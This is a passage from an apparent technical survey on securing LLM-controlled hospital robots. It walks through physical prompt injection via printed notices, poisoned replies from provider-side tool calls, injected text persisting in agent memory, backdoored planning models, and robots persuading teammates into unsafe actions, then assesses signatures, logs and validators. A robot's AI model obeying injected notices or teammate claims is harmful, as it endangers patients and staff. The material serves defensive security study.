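Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha argue that this makes attacks on perception much worse than before, because an older attack could only cause a misclassification, whereas this one can change the whole plan. That seems to understate what the older attacks could do. Moulard and colleagues describe a robot that follows an object and drives faster the further away the object appears to be. A malicious tracking program could report the object as very distant, so that the robot suddenly accelerates and hurts the user. The attacker could also steer the robot by shifting the reported position left or right.

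The language model does make such control easier to gain and broader. The attacker on the tracking robot first has to get a malicious program installed, and can then only influence how the robot follows. An attacker who puts text in front of a camera needs only a sheet of paper, and can request anything in the robot's library of skills. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,670 trials with robots that sorted objects, in which instructions placed in view succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B.

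### A poisoned reply inside the provider's systems

A language model can consult online services in two ways. In one, the model requests a call, and the edge server makes it and returns the reply to the model. In the other, the model's provider makes the call from its own data centre while the model is generating its answer. In this second case, the edge server sends a prompt and receives a plan, but cannot observe what happens in between.

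The third attack uses this hidden exchange. An attacker who controls an online service, such as a database of site rules, prepares a reply that contains instructions. The model queries the service and returns a plan influenced by the reply. The edge server then forwards the plan to the robot. The attacker never accesses the hospital's network, and the hospital's staff may not know that the model uses the service.

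No program in the hospital can see, record or block the exchange, so the safeguard of mediation is missing. A validator on the edge server could still reject the final plan if it broke a fixed rule, but it could not find out why the plan had changed. Provenance labels would be of limited use for the same reason. If the online service supplied a new destination, the hospital's software could record only that the destination came from the model.

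Information can also leak out this way. An injected instruction may cause the model to call a service the attacker owns and include details of the task in the request. A hospital can see these exchanges again if it switches off the provider's tools and makes all such calls through its own server. It then has a record of every reply, although a recorded reply can still be poisoned.

### Memory that repeats an injection

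In all three attacks, the harmful text and the harmful movement occur in the same planning cycle, but memory can delay the movement until a later cycle. The modelled edge server builds prompts from two stores, one for session history and one for standing prompts and policies. If injected text gets into either store, it returns to the model whenever the server retrieves that entry, with no further action by the attacker.

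Suppose the delivery robot reads a false notice on Monday and the agent saves a note that deliveries for Station 101 now go to Station 103. A porter takes the notice down on Tuesday. On Wednesday the agent reads its own note and sends the package to Station 103. An investigator who inspects the corridor that afternoon will find nothing wrong there. Changing passwords won't help, because the attacker no longer needs access. Someone has to find the note and delete it. A false entry in the policy store would be worse, because it could affect every user's orders, not only those in one session.

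Even a short memory can carry an error forward. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, built a mobile robot that sends a new prompt to a language model at every step. They write the commands at step *i* as

C<sub>i</sub> = L(I<sub>i</sub> | Y, R<sub>i−1</sub>)

L is the language model, I<sub>i</sub> is the current input (a camera image, a laser-scanner image and the human instruction), and Y is the fixed system prompt. R<sub>i−1</sub> contains the commands from the previous step and their results. If an injected instruction causes a command at one step, that command is therefore part of the input at the next, even if the injected text is no longer in view.

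Zhang and colleagues included this memory as a defence. The system can compare a new command with earlier ones and detect an abrupt change. Their framework, which also has a security prompt and a rule-based collision check, improved performance under injection attacks by 30.8 per cent over a baseline without it, but this figure does not isolate the memory's contribution. Whether memory exposes an injection or preserves it depends largely on what the system stores. Zhang and colleagues keep records with fixed fields, such as location, orientation, earlier commands and detected obstacles. These leave less room for injected text than free-text notes that an agent writes for itself.

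Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha argue from the structure of the system that poisoned memory makes an injection recur. They did not test this, but it is hard to see how a system that stores unfiltered text and later puts it back into the prompt could avoid the problem.

### Status messages that mislead the supervisor

An attacker can cause harm without changing any commands by falsifying the reports that travel back from the robot. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, gives the malware Stuxnet as an example. Stuxnet replayed earlier process data to the operators while it interfered with the machinery. MITRE says that during such an attack the process "could be in a much different state than what is reported".

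In the robot's case, the effect of an attack depends on where the attacker intervenes. A false report on the wireless link between the robot and the edge server gives both the planning software and the human supervisor wrong information. If the attacker instead changes the message between the server and the supervisor's screen, only the supervisor is misled. The planning software still works with correct data, so no automatic comparison inside the server would reveal the change.

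Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha conclude that falsified status messages eliminate the safeguard of a human in the loop, but this is true only if the supervisor has no other view of the robot.

False reports can also lead the supervisor to issue harmful commands, which MITRE warns may cause faults or catastrophic failures. If the screen shows the delivery robot still waiting at the pharmacy when it is already in a doorway full of people, the nurse may reasonably send it off again. The most dangerous false report is probably that the robot has stopped, because a technician who believes it may reach into the machine. For that reason, the older industrial practice of cutting the power and locking the switch does not rely on what a screen displays.

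### One robot and a trusted model

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha derived their attacks from a diagram, with support from earlier experiments by others, and have not yet tested them on a physical robot. A diagram can show that a path exists, but not how often an attack along it would succeed. Their diagram includes cameras but not microphones, which would add more entry points. It also includes only one robot, but *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) has since shown in simulation that an injection can spread from one robot to others.

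The analysis also assumes a trustworthy supply chain for the model, meaning that nobody has tampered with it during training or delivery. Engineers do not usually make that assumption about other software. Moulard and colleagues warn that an attacker may compromise a third-party component during distribution, and they advise against trusting such components at all. Robot makers that do not train their own language models may get them from a third party, as Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* reports, in which case the model is a third-party component too. *MuTRAP* (2025), which Binghamton University researchers presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, demonstrated that a planning model with a hidden backdoor can direct a mobile robot to carry out a harmful plan.

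Some safeguards are less useful when the model itself is compromised. A validator outside the model works the same way whether an unsafe plan comes from a backdoor, a notice or a mistake. But if the hospital has the model review its own plans, the attacker has already altered the component doing the review.

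## How can a robot know who is behind a command that arrives over a network?

A delivery robot that receives an order over a network has only the message to identify the sender, and anyone who can reach the network can put a nurse's name in the sender field. A digital signature ties the message to a key, which is harder to fake than a name.

### What a signature proves

The sender keeps a secret number, the private key, and the robot has access to a matching public key. The sender's software computes a signature from the private key and the whole message. The robot then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If someone on the network changes "Station 101" to "Station 103" in the message, the check fails, and the attacker cannot compute a new matching signature without the private key.

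A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this message, but the holder may be a thief who has taken the nurse's phone. The signature also does not show how the message came to be written. If a false notice misleads an agent into ordering the package delivered to Station 103, the agent's signature on that command is still valid, so the robot cannot tell from it whether the agent reasoned soundly or whether any person wanted the package to go there.

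### RCAN and its standing

RCAN, an open protocol for addressing and commanding robots, has detailed rules for a robot that commands another robot on a person's behalf. According to RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026), Craig Merry designed and maintains the protocol and hopes to hand it over to an independent Robot Registry Foundation. The foundation "does not yet exist as a legal entity", according to its draft charter, RCAN's *Robot Registry Foundation Governance Proposal*.

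There is little sign that anyone outside the project uses RCAN. The release notes for version 3.1 justify an incompatible change to one section on the grounds that it had "zero production consumers". OpenCastor, the main software that implements the protocol, comes from the same project, and the example robots in OpenCastor's *RCAN Protocol*, Bob and Alex, are both built on a small hobby computer. Independent security tests are hard to find, though the project does look for faults itself. OpenCastor's changelog lists fixes for a signature check that could be bypassed, a permission check that was skipped and a login token that could be bypassed. RCAN is best read as a worked-out proposal whose claims have to be checked against its own documents.

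Every robot in RCAN has an address of the form `rcan://registry/manufacturer/model/version/device-id`. Anyone can type an address, so the address alone doesn't prove identity. The robot's registry entry links its address to a public key, so anyone who can change that entry can decide whose signatures count as the robot's.

A login token states the sender's role. RCAN's *Role-Based Access Control* defines seven:

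| Level | Role | Main powers | Commands per minute | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GUEST | View status, chat | 10 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | OPERATOR | Operate the robot in permitted modes | 100 | 2 hours |
| 2.5 | CONTRIBUTOR | Lend idle computing power only | 200 | 4 hours |
| 3 | ADMIN | Configure the robot, manage users | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| 4 | M2M_PEER | A robot that commands other robots | No limit | No limit |
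| 5 | CREATOR | Full control of hardware and software | No limit | No limit |
| 6 | M2M_TRUSTED | A system that commands a whole fleet | No limit | 24 hours |

The rate limits would hardly restrain an agent, whose 20 to 60 calls a minute are well within an OPERATOR's allowance.

A more serious problem is that the numbering ranks a peer robot above a human administrator, and each role inherits the permissions of those below it. Read literally, these rules give the robot the administrator's powers, although another rule on the same page reserves configuration changes for ADMIN and CREATOR. RCAN's rules on human approval still refer to an older role, OWNER, at level 4, which is now the level for robots. Code that checks the number but not the name would let a robot give an approval meant for a person. Only the foundation, which has yet to be set up, may issue tokens for level 6.

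### Copied and delayed messages

A signature stays valid when an attacker records a message and sends it again. MITRE's *Missing Message Replay Protection* cites an incident in which intruders set off tornado sirens across Dallas, most likely by replaying a recorded radio signal.

To counter this, RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention* requires a robot to reject any message more than 30 seconds old, or more than 10 seconds old for safety messages such as an emergency stop. Operators can set the ordinary limit anywhere between 5 and 300 seconds. The robot also remembers the identifier of every message it has received within the time limit and rejects any repeat, which catches copies too recent to fail the age check. It makes both checks before it verifies the signature, which takes far more computation, so that a flood of copies does not tie up its processor.

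Neither test catches a message that an attacker holds back and delivers once, 25 seconds late, because its identifier is new and its timestamp is recent enough. The delay hardly matters for a drive to Station 101, since the navigation software looks for obstacles along the way. But an order to move an arm 30 centimetres forward may have been safe when the nurse sent it and dangerous by the time it arrives, if a colleague has leaned in. The robot therefore needs a safety check at the moment of movement, even when the signature is valid.

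### A command that passes through an agent and another robot

Suppose a nurse asks an agent to have package P1 brought to Station 101. The agent instructs robot A, an arm in the pharmacy, to pick up the package. A then commands robot B, the delivery robot, to take it to the station. B has never had contact with the nurse or the agent.

RCAN's *Command Delegation and Chain of Custody* requires the arm to attach a delegation chain, with one signed record for each hop. Each record contains the issuer's address, the person for whom the chain operates, the time, the permissions passed on (the scope) and the issuer's signature. If the hospital has registered the agent with a key of its own, this chain has three records, signed by the nurse, the agent and the arm. RCAN allows at most four hops.

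Before it acts, B has to check that the chain is not too long, that every signature is valid, that the nurse herself is allowed to control B, that no hop grants more than the one before it, and that no record is more than an hour old. It must also save the whole chain in its log.

| Step | What B can verify | What B cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse to agent | The nurse's key granted "control" within the last hour, and she may control B | What she asked for, or who was using her key |
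| Agent to robot A | The agent's key passed on no more than it received | Whether the model understood her, or had read a false notice |
| Robot A to robot B | A's key signed this command, and nobody has altered it since | Whether A's software is compromised, or whether A changed the destination |
| Arrival at B | The message is recent and its identifier is new | Whether the movement is still safe |

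The right-hand column is long because a hop record contains little information about the task. None of its listed fields contains the command, the message's identifier or the name of the party receiving the authority. The nurse's record grants "control", which in RCAN covers issuing commands, driving motors and running stored behaviours. A compromised arm could therefore attach the record to a different command, such as a drive to Station 103, until the hour is up. A signature over the order, as in Chepuri and Srivastava's design, would tie her authority to one package and one station.

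The listed checks do not require the nurse's own signature. In the sample message in RCAN's *Physical AI Safety*, the chain has a single record, signed by a robot, that names a human operator. B would learn from it only that the robot claims to act for that person. The same page asserts that a compromised robot A "cannot issue arbitrary commands" to robot B unless the person named holds the required permission on B. That is a weak assurance in a hospital, where many nurses hold that permission and A need only name one of them. A simple fix is for B to refuse any chain whose first record lacks the person's own signature.

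RCAN also has two routes that don't require a chain. On one of them, a person who commands a robot directly can leave the chain empty, because the login token already identifies her. If the agent uses the nurse's login, B receives what looks like a direct operator command. RCAN's sample log entry has this form. It names an operator as the sender, leaves the chain empty and records in a separate block that GPT-4o produced the command. But RCAN's *AI Accountability* only recommends that block. From the second of its four conformance levels, a robot must also mark commands that a model wrote, but it can mark only those it knows about, and nothing in a command sent by an outside agent with a borrowed login tells the robot that a model wrote it.

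The other route is the M2M_PEER role, which RCAN added in version 2.1. Once an administrator has authorised a pair of robots, one can command the other with no person involved at the time. But under the older delegation rule, a robot must reject every command from another robot that arrives without a delegation chain, so the two rules conflict as written. If the newer rule prevails, B can trace the command to the administrator who approved the pairing, but that person may know nothing about this delivery.

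### Persuasion between authorised robots

Robot A, the arm, can influence B without giving it a command. If the arm reports that Station 101 is closed, B's own language model may send it to Station 103 instead. Delegation chains accompany commands, so this report has none. The report would also pass any signature check, because it does come from the arm, and the arm is a member of the team.

Experiments show that robots controlled by language models are often persuaded in this way. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outsider who could talk to only one robot influenced whole teams in warehouse, hospital and escort scenarios, in as few as three rounds.

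In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, the same team (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then compared three ways of organising the communication. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B in five simulated tasks: a warehouse patrol, a hospital, an escort for hazardous cargo, a patrol by ground robots and drones, and matching items to carriers.

| Communication structure | Headline rate | What the rate counts |
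|---|---|---|
| Robots talk directly to one another | 96.7% | Cases in which the first robot passed on the outsider's claim and another robot took it up |
| A central planner drafts a plan, then the robots discuss it | 97.8% | Successful unsafe actions |
| A central planner revises the plan after feedback from the robots | 88.3% | Unsafe actions triggered, out of those the task definition listed |

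These rates measure different things, and the team did not run every task under every structure, so they cannot show which structure is safest. They do show that a central planner does not solve the problem. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might resist better. Huang, Liu and colleagues chose two of them because commercial robot dogs use them or closely related models. That is a fair reason, since robots often stay in service after their models become outdated.

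The paper explains this as a confused deputy problem. A robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept the same content in a teammate's status report. In the experiments, the attacker could not tamper with the communication software, so every message between robots really came from the robot named as its sender. RCAN was not tested, but its signatures would have been valid on all of those messages.

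Safety instructions in the robots' prompts reduced the average strength of the spread by 25 to 30 per cent, depending on whether the attacker was an outsider or controlled a robot in the team. A gate did better by tracing each claim to its source and looking for supporting evidence before another robot could reuse it. Huang, Liu and colleagues report that the gate cut the violation rate from 70.0 to 36.6 per cent. That is still far too high for a hospital, but the approach is sound. In the example, B would ask for evidence that Station 101 is closed, such as a door sensor reading, whichever robot makes the claim.

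### Records that can explain a movement

When B runs into someone, an investigator will search its log for the cause. The log may also matter to the operator for legal reasons. The preprint *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that EU rules on machinery, AI and product liability specify a consequence for lacking evidence about how a machine behaved.

Each possible cause needs its own kind of record, and RCAN requires only some of them:

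| Possible cause | What the log has to contain | What RCAN requires |
|---|---|---|
| The order | Its wording, who gave it and the delegation chain | The sender's identity and any chain |
| The model's output | The model and its version, everything it received with the source of each part, and the call it proposed | A mark that a model wrote the command, from the second conformance level |
| A sensor reading | The readings and images in use at that moment, with their times | Nothing in the command log |
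| The network or the controller | The message as it arrived and the motion the robot actually made | The message's identifier, time and outcome |

RCAN also recommends a separate "thought log", which can hold the instruction, a snapshot of the model's context, the proposed action and the model's stated reasoning. An investigator would need the context most, because she could find the notice that caused the package to go to Station 103 only there. The stated reasoning is weaker evidence, since a model's account of its own work can be inaccurate.

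The log also can't show whether the robot moved as ordered, because under RCAN's *Safety Invariants* the robot writes the entry just before it passes the command to the motors. The outcome "ok" can therefore mean only that the command passed the checks. To check the movement, an investigator needs to match the entry by time with position and wheel data from elsewhere. Ordinary robot software also leaves gaps in its logs. In *The accountability gap in ROS2*, a discussion among robot developers, one participant complains that the standard navigation software logs which program acted but not which version of its policy.

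### What a hash chain reveals

A log is useful only if nobody has rewritten it since the accident. RCAN protects its log with a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data in such a way that any change to the data changes the code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it. In simplified form, the code for record *r*<sub>i</sub> is

h<sub>i</sub> = HMAC<sub>K</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

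HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input. If someone edits record 40 in the log, its HMAC code no longer matches. Repairing that code breaks the link to record 41, repairing that link breaks the one to record 42, and so on to the end of the log.

If the chain has no key, a forger can recompute all the later codes and the chain will still look intact. *Audit hash chain HMAC consideration* (2026) explains that this is why the developers of an extension for TYPO3, a system for managing websites, switched to a chain keyed with HMAC. This stops forgers who don't have the key, but HMAC uses the same key to make and check codes, so anyone who can verify the log can also rewrite it.

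RCAN states that a change to any record "by any party, including the operator" is detectable, which is more than this design supports. The project's own Python software builds the chain from a single secret that the person running it supplies, as the example code for RCAN shows. An operator who has that secret can edit a record, recompute everything after it and pass the check. RCAN's *Conformance Test Suite v1.2* includes a test that a tampered record breaks the chain, which happens if the person tampering does not recompute the rest of the chain. The documentation for *auditchain*, a comparable Python library, correctly claims only that the library prevents silent rewriting by a party who does not hold the key.

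Signatures partly make up for this, because the operator of robot B cannot forge the nurse's signature on an order. He can still delete her orders, and if he has B's private key, he can sign new versions of B's own messages. RCAN's mark for commands written by a model does not protect against him either, because the robot computes the mark with its own private key and checks it against its own log.

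Keeping a copy of the log's codes outside the hospital would expose most attempts to rewrite it. z4j's *HMAC audit chain*, the documentation for another keyed log, warns that someone with the secret and access to the database can delete the latest entries and sign replacements, and it recommends regularly exporting the codes to separate storage. If the hospital sent B's latest code to its insurer every hour, any change to entries logged before then would conflict with the insurer's copy. The operator could still rewrite whatever B had logged since the last copy, which may include the minutes before the accident.

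Copying the log does not help if an entry was false or missing from the start. If a compromised program falsely reports that a corridor is clear, the log will preserve that report and the codes will match. The investigator can discover the error only by comparing the log with a source the program did not control, such as the building's cameras or the log of another robot that was there.

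## What can automatic validation catch?

A command with a valid signature can still drive a robot into a patient. A validator examines the command regardless of who sent it, and how much it can catch depends on the information available to it. Some checks need only the tool call, while others also need the robot's position, the layout of the ward or the previous steps.

| Check | What the software needs | A command it stops | A command it misses |
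|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The tool's schema | A delivery with no destination | A complete order for the wrong station |
| Permitted functions | A list of allowed functions | A change to the robot's settings | A permitted drive that ends in a private office |
| Numeric limits | A range for each number | A drive at 1.5 metres per second | A drive at 0.8 metres per second towards a patient |
| State of the robot | Sensor readings and a map | A drive forward with a trolley 20 centimetres ahead | A drive towards a glass door that the laser scanner does not detect |
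| Whole sequence | The full plan and rules that connect its steps | A trip through the isolation ward and on to a clean ward without disinfection | Putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away, if no rule connects the two |

The checks lower in the table can catch harms that the upper ones cannot, but they depend on more information, any of which may be false. Changing the robot's surroundings, for example by posting a notice, does not change a tool's schema. But a check on the robot's state is only as reliable as the sensors, and a check on a whole plan also needs a correct map and a rule for the harm in question.

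### Types, units and permissions

Device Context Protocol shows what the simpler checks can do. The maker of a device writes a manifest, a file that lists the device's functions and the capability a caller needs for each one. The manifest also gives each parameter a type and, where they apply, a physical unit and a range. For example, a lamp's brightness is a percentage from 0 to 100, and only a caller with the capability `lamp.write` may change it. The Bridge on the host computer checks every call against the manifest. Some functions also support a dry run, in which the device returns the predicted result without carrying out the call.

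Yang tested these checks on a smart lamp. Five language models from four Chinese companies produced 675 tool calls in response to adversarial prompts of six kinds. The results for four of those kinds differ enormously:

| What the prompt tried to cause | Calls the Bridge rejected |
|---|---|
| Use of a function without permission | 100% |
| Obedience to injected text | 78% |
| A value outside the range | 11% |
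| A value in the wrong unit | 6% |

The first figure is the most reliable. The models made 138 calls to restart the lamp, which the caller had no permission to do, and the Bridge rejected all of them. The same calls passed a check against plain MCP tool descriptions, because these have no field for what a caller may do. The Bridge's permission check depends only on whether the function is on the caller's list of permitted functions, so a model cannot get past it by rewording the call. But the list does not restrict the values passed to a function, so it would not limit a delivery agent to one station.

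The two low figures look worse than they are because, according to Yang, the models had usually corrected the number before they made the call. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, they mostly sent 100, so the Bridge had nothing to reject. Unit errors are harder to catch because a number in the wrong unit can still be in range. If someone tells a robot to back up two feet and the model sends 2 to a field in metres, the robot moves more than three times as far as intended, and a limit of 5 metres does not prevent it. Declaring the unit helps the model convert correctly, but the Bridge receives only the result.

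The 78 per cent figure for injected text needs some caution because it partly measures a fix made for this test. In 153 of the 160 calls, the model copied the injected text into the lamp's label, and in the other 7 it followed the text and tried to restart the lamp. The permission check caught all 7 restart attempts, and limits on length and permitted characters caught 118 of the labels. Yang had added these limits after an earlier run in which every such label passed. The result is still useful to robot designers, who can often replace a free-text field with a list of permitted values.

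The checks add almost no delay. On the same small computer, a call and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with the checks and 15.59 milliseconds over a simpler connection without them.

### ROSClaw's contract

In March 2026, Cardenas and colleagues described the boundary between a model and a robot as a contract with four parts:

*C* = ⟨A, O, V, L⟩

A is the list of tools with their parameters, O is the software that converts sensor data into a standard form for the model, V is the validator, and L is the log. At each step, the agent receives an observation and proposes a tool call *u*. The validator then returns a decision *d* and a reason *r*:

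(d, r) = V(u; P, M), where d is ALLOW or BLOCK

The validator checks each proposed command against P, the safety policy, and M, a description of what the robot can do. It can only pass the command or block it. If the agent asks for 1.2 metres per second and the limit is 1.0, the validator cannot reduce the speed or hold the command until a person decides. The log keeps every proposal, including blocked ones.

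For the wheeled robot, the policy consists of a list of permitted functions and two speed limits. The agent may publish velocities, send navigation goals and read certain sensors, but it may not call services or change parameters. Without the list, an agent could avoid the speed limits by sending its commands through a different channel. ROSClaw also detects everything that the robot's software offers and describes it to the model. Cardenas and colleagues stress that this description is for information only, so it may include functions that the validator blocks.

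The limits are 1.0 metre per second for driving and 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second for turning. They apply only to velocities that the agent itself publishes, so a hospital has to limit the navigation software's speed separately. An optional guard blocks forward motion if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 centimetres.

### Four models under the same rules

Cardenas and colleagues tested the validator with ten adversarial tasks, such as orders to drive at top speed or disregard the safety rules. They gave each task to four models ten times, for 100 prompts per model, and counted how many prompts led to at least one proposal that the validator blocked.

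| Model | Prompts with a blocked proposal | 95% confidence interval | Typical excess over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 4.7–16.4% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 8.4–22.2% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 22.5–40.9% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 33.5–53.0% | 57% |

The last column gives the median over the prompts in which the model proposed an excessive speed. Llama broke the rules more often than the other models, and by a wider margin when it did. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance, but Llama's difference from each of them is too large for that. In a smaller test on a humanoid, the rates rose to between 14 and 54 per cent, and the models ranked in the same order. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the rise to the humanoid's larger set of functions, which gives a model more ways to break the rules.

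Newer models have since superseded all four, and Cardenas and colleagues offer the percentages as an illustration of their method, not as a lasting ranking. The choice of model will probably continue to affect how much work the validator has to do.

They also tested whether telling the model the limits helps, using GPT-5.2 in ROSClaw and in ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Both setups had the same robot, prompts, limits and permitted functions, and the validator enforced the limits whether or not the model could see them.

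| Framework | Limits shown to the model | Prompts with a blocked proposal | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 9% | 84.0% |
| ROSClaw | No | 12% | 82.5% |
| ROSA | Yes | 14% | 75.5% |
| ROSA | No | 22% | 73.0% |

The rate was lower in both frameworks when the model could see the limits. Showing them takes almost no effort, so a designer may as well do it. The evidence that ROSClaw is the safer framework is weaker. With the limits shown, its rate was 9 prompts in a hundred, against 14 for the other framework. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude gave the same two figures, and Cardenas and colleagues found that difference not statistically significant. They suggest that ROSClaw does better because it describes the robot's functions more uniformly and gives the model usable reasons for a refusal. That may be right, but they built ROSClaw, and an independent repetition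 would be more convincing.

### What "no out-of-policy action" means

Cardenas and colleagues report that the robot never executed an out-of-policy action. An action is out of policy only if it breaks a rule that the validator enforces, so a working validator guarantees this result whether or not the policy is safe. The result would have been the same with a speed limit of 100 metres per second, even though the validator would have blocked hardly anything.

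The zero result confirms that the software works as its designers intended, even when a model keeps trying, but it does not rule out harm from commands within the limits. Cardenas and colleagues write that other layers have to prevent collisions and keep the robot inside its work area. The limits also don't restrict how long a movement lasts. A robot driving at half the permitted speed covers 30 metres in a minute, enough to leave the ward. The delivery to Station 103 would pass every rule because it is safe, even though it is not permitted.

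For the same reason, the percentages in the table of models do not measure how often each model behaved dangerously. Validation blocked none of GPT-5.2's proposals for 91 of its 100 prompts, but some of the movements the model proposed could still have been dangerous in a crowded corridor.

### From safety rules to temporal logic

A speed limit is the same in every room, but many safety rules depend on what is in the room. "Do not block exits" means nothing to a robot until something tells it where the exits are. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system called RoboGuard that turns such general rules into exact ones for the robot's current surroundings. It works in five steps:

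1. A designer writes general rules in ordinary language and describes the robot's functions.
2. As the robot moves, its software updates a map that lists regions and objects and how they connect.
3. A separate language model reads the rules and the map, reasons about each rule in writing, and produces constraints for this scene.
4. Conventional software translates the agent's plan into the same notation as the constraints and tests whether the plan satisfies them.
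5. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

The notation is temporal logic, which adds statements about order in time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "at some later point", and ¬ means "not". For a scene with a person and a doorway, RoboGuard's model produced these two constraints, among others:

G ¬goto(person_1)

G (goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))

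The first constraint forbids the robot from ever driving to the person. The second requires that whenever the robot drives to the doorway, it later does something other than drive there. To test a plan, the software converts the constraints into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each step of the plan moves the automaton to a new state, and the plan passes if the automaton ends in a permitted state.

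The separate model never receives the user's request, so a malicious order cannot make it ignore the rules. Conventional software makes the final decision and always gives the same result for the same plan and constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues can therefore guarantee that the resulting plan is safe "as determined by the safety specifications".

The doorway example shows why that condition matters. The model wrote that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the constraint only requires a different action at some later point. The software enforces the formula exactly as written, so it would accept a plan in which the robot drives to the doorway and then inspects a shelf from there. Inspecting is a different action from driving, but the robot would still be blocking the exit.

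RoboGuard nevertheless performed well in tests. Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. They tried 70 requests for harmful behaviour, such as entering a forbidden area or colliding with a person, in each of three simulated settings. An automated attack on the planner's safety training succeeded in 92.3 per cent of cases without RoboGuard and in 2.3 per cent with it. When the attack could observe RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, the rate was 5.2 per cent. The robot still carried out all ten harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded, although with so few trials the true failure rate could be up to about 8 per cent.

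The weak point is how well the model writes the constraints. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the attack's success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. In their example, the constraints then left out the person and banned the robot from the doorway altogether, which made them both too loose and too strict. A newer model might write better constraints, but that would need testing.

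RoboGuard also needs a correct map. In one trial, the robot was ordered to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no person at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant constraint and let the robot explore. It blocked the plan as soon as the camera detected someone. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no constraint against the collision.

### A second model as judge

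Some harmful plans consist entirely of individually harmless steps. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee, doing other chores in between. To enforce a rule against serving bleach, a validator would have to track the cup's contents through the whole plan, and someone would have to think of the rule beforehand.

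PROTEA has a language model judge the plan instead. The software first removes objects unrelated to the plan to shorten the judge's input. For each step, the judge receives the proposed action, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far, and it answers "malicious" or "not malicious". If the answer is "not malicious", a second call to the model works out how the step changes the objects, and the software stores the result for the next step. The judge therefore still has the record that the cup contains bleach when the robot reaches for the coffee.

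PROTEA relies on a model's judgement instead of fixed rules, so it is not strictly a validator. It can catch a harm for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody can prove what it will do with the next plan. Its memory can also fail. If the model omits the bleach when it updates the cup's state, the later steps will look harmless. A 20-step plan also needs about 40 model calls, whereas RoboGuard needs one to write its constraints.

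To test such judges, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans and created malicious versions by inserting harmful behaviour. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separate the harmful ones. Six models first judged complete plans in a single pass. At least 90 per cent of the plans each model flagged were malicious, but Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Phi-4 missed a large share of the malicious plans. PROTEA's memory and step-by-step checks are meant to prevent such misses. Shiqi Zhang, one of its developers, described PROTEA to Popular Science as "reasonably accurate".

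False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a hospital than in a test set, because almost every real plan is harmless. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is malicious, and that a judge catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless plans. Of 100,000 plans, it would flag 90 malicious and 999 harmless ones, or about eleven false alarms for every real one. Staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

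### Confidence thresholds

RCAN also sets a minimum confidence for each type of action. In its sample configuration, the model must report a confidence of at least 0.85 to drive, 0.90 to handle objects, 0.70 to stream video and 0.50 to trigger an emergency stop. If the reported confidence is too low, the software blocks the command and logs the refusal. RCAN claims that a model has no way to send a low-confidence command to handle an object.

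The claim may be true and still offer little protection, because the number comes from the model being checked. For example, the false notice that redirects the package to Station 103 is clearly printed and shows no sign of being false, so the model may well report 0.95. That is above the gate's threshold of 0.85, so the command goes through. The number reflects the model's confidence after reading its input, part of which the attacker wrote. After a refusal, the model could also propose the same drive again with a higher number, and the gate could not detect whether anything else had changed.

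A confidence threshold is more useful against ordinary uncertainty than against attacks, provided that the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of commands with a reported confidence of 0.90 are correct. Even then, a robot that handles 200 objects a day at this confidence level would make about 20 mistakes a day. Engineers can measure calibration on ordinary deliveries, but the result would not apply to attacks, because an attacker looks for cases in which the model is confident and wrong. RCAN has no measurements yet and lists its tests of how often the gates reject commands as "in progress".

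The threshold for the emergency stop is too high, even though it is the lowest of the four. An agent that is 40 per cent sure that someone is in danger ought to stop the robot, and this configuration would prevent that. An unnecessary stop usually wastes a minute or two, so the sensible threshold is zero.

A designer could get a measure of uncertainty from software that the language model does not control. Navigation software, for instance, can estimate the uncertainty in the robot's position. A rule could then block driving whenever this uncertainty exceeds half a metre, regardless of how confident the language model is.

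### Why a refusal is not a validator

Language models refuse some dangerous orders on their own, but these refusals don't give a robot maker an independent check. The same model proposes the commands and judges them, using the same images and text. If someone deceives the model about the scene, its safety judgments will rest on the same false information as its commands.

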